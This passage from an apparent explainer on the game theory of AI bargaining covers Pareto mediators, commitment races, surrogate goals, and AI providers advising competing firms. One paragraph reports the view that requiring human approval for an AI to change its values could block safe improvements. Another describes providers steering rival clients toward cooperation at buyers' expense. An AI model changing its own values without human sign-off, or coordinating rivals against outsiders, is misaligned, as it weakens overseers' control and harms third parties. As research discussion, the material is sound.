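A trusted mediator would be simpler. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) proposes one that lets players submit their intended actions and choose whether to delegate. The mediator looks for actions that raise the total payoff of those who delegate without making any of them worse off than their intended actions would have. With two players, neither can lose by delegating. But the mediator has to know what each outcome is worth to each player, which bargainers try to hide.

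A hasty commitment can rule out a safe improvement later. If an agent must sue whenever talks fail, arbitration is no longer an option. The Center on Long-Term Risk worries that developers could accidentally create this problem, for example by forbidding an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs left no humans to ask, an AI under this rule could not adopt a surrogate goal. The Center also reports that current models reason poorly about safe improvements, although this is only an informal impression so far.

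### Who gains when the race ends?

People outside the negotiation may prefer the race to continue. In the quantity market, tough managers cost the two owners $224 in total but save buyers $352. A platform that counted only the owners' profits would ban tough managers, leaving owners and buyers together $128 worse off. Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest treating affected outsiders as players in the design game, which would reverse the platform's decision here. Outsiders have much less reason to want the race to continue when its winners use their commitments for extortion or when firms waste money on failed talks.

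A race could also end if competing firms use the same AI provider. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) analyzes providers that advise many clients and want them to do well on average. If each provider advises clients on only one side of the game, the outcomes are the same as without providers. But a provider that advises both sides takes into account the harm its clients do to each other. In the quantity market, a provider that advised both firms would want them to make 15 units each, and buyers would pay $70.

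A smaller provider can exploit cooperation of this kind. In one example, a prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection gives each player −4. One provider advises 90% of clients on each side, and another advises the remaining 10%. In the only equilibrium, the large provider tells its clients to cooperate and the small one tells its clients to defect. The large provider's clients average −2.3 and the small one's average −0.4, so both groups do better than if everyone defected, but the defectors do best.

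Shaki and colleagues keep each provider's share of clients fixed. If clients could switch, many would presumably move to the small provider, and the large one would have less and less reason to recommend cooperation. However, they prove that providers who meet repeatedly can continue to cooperate with each other, even though they can't see which provider advised whom. Buyers in the quantity market therefore can't count on a small provider to bring the price down.
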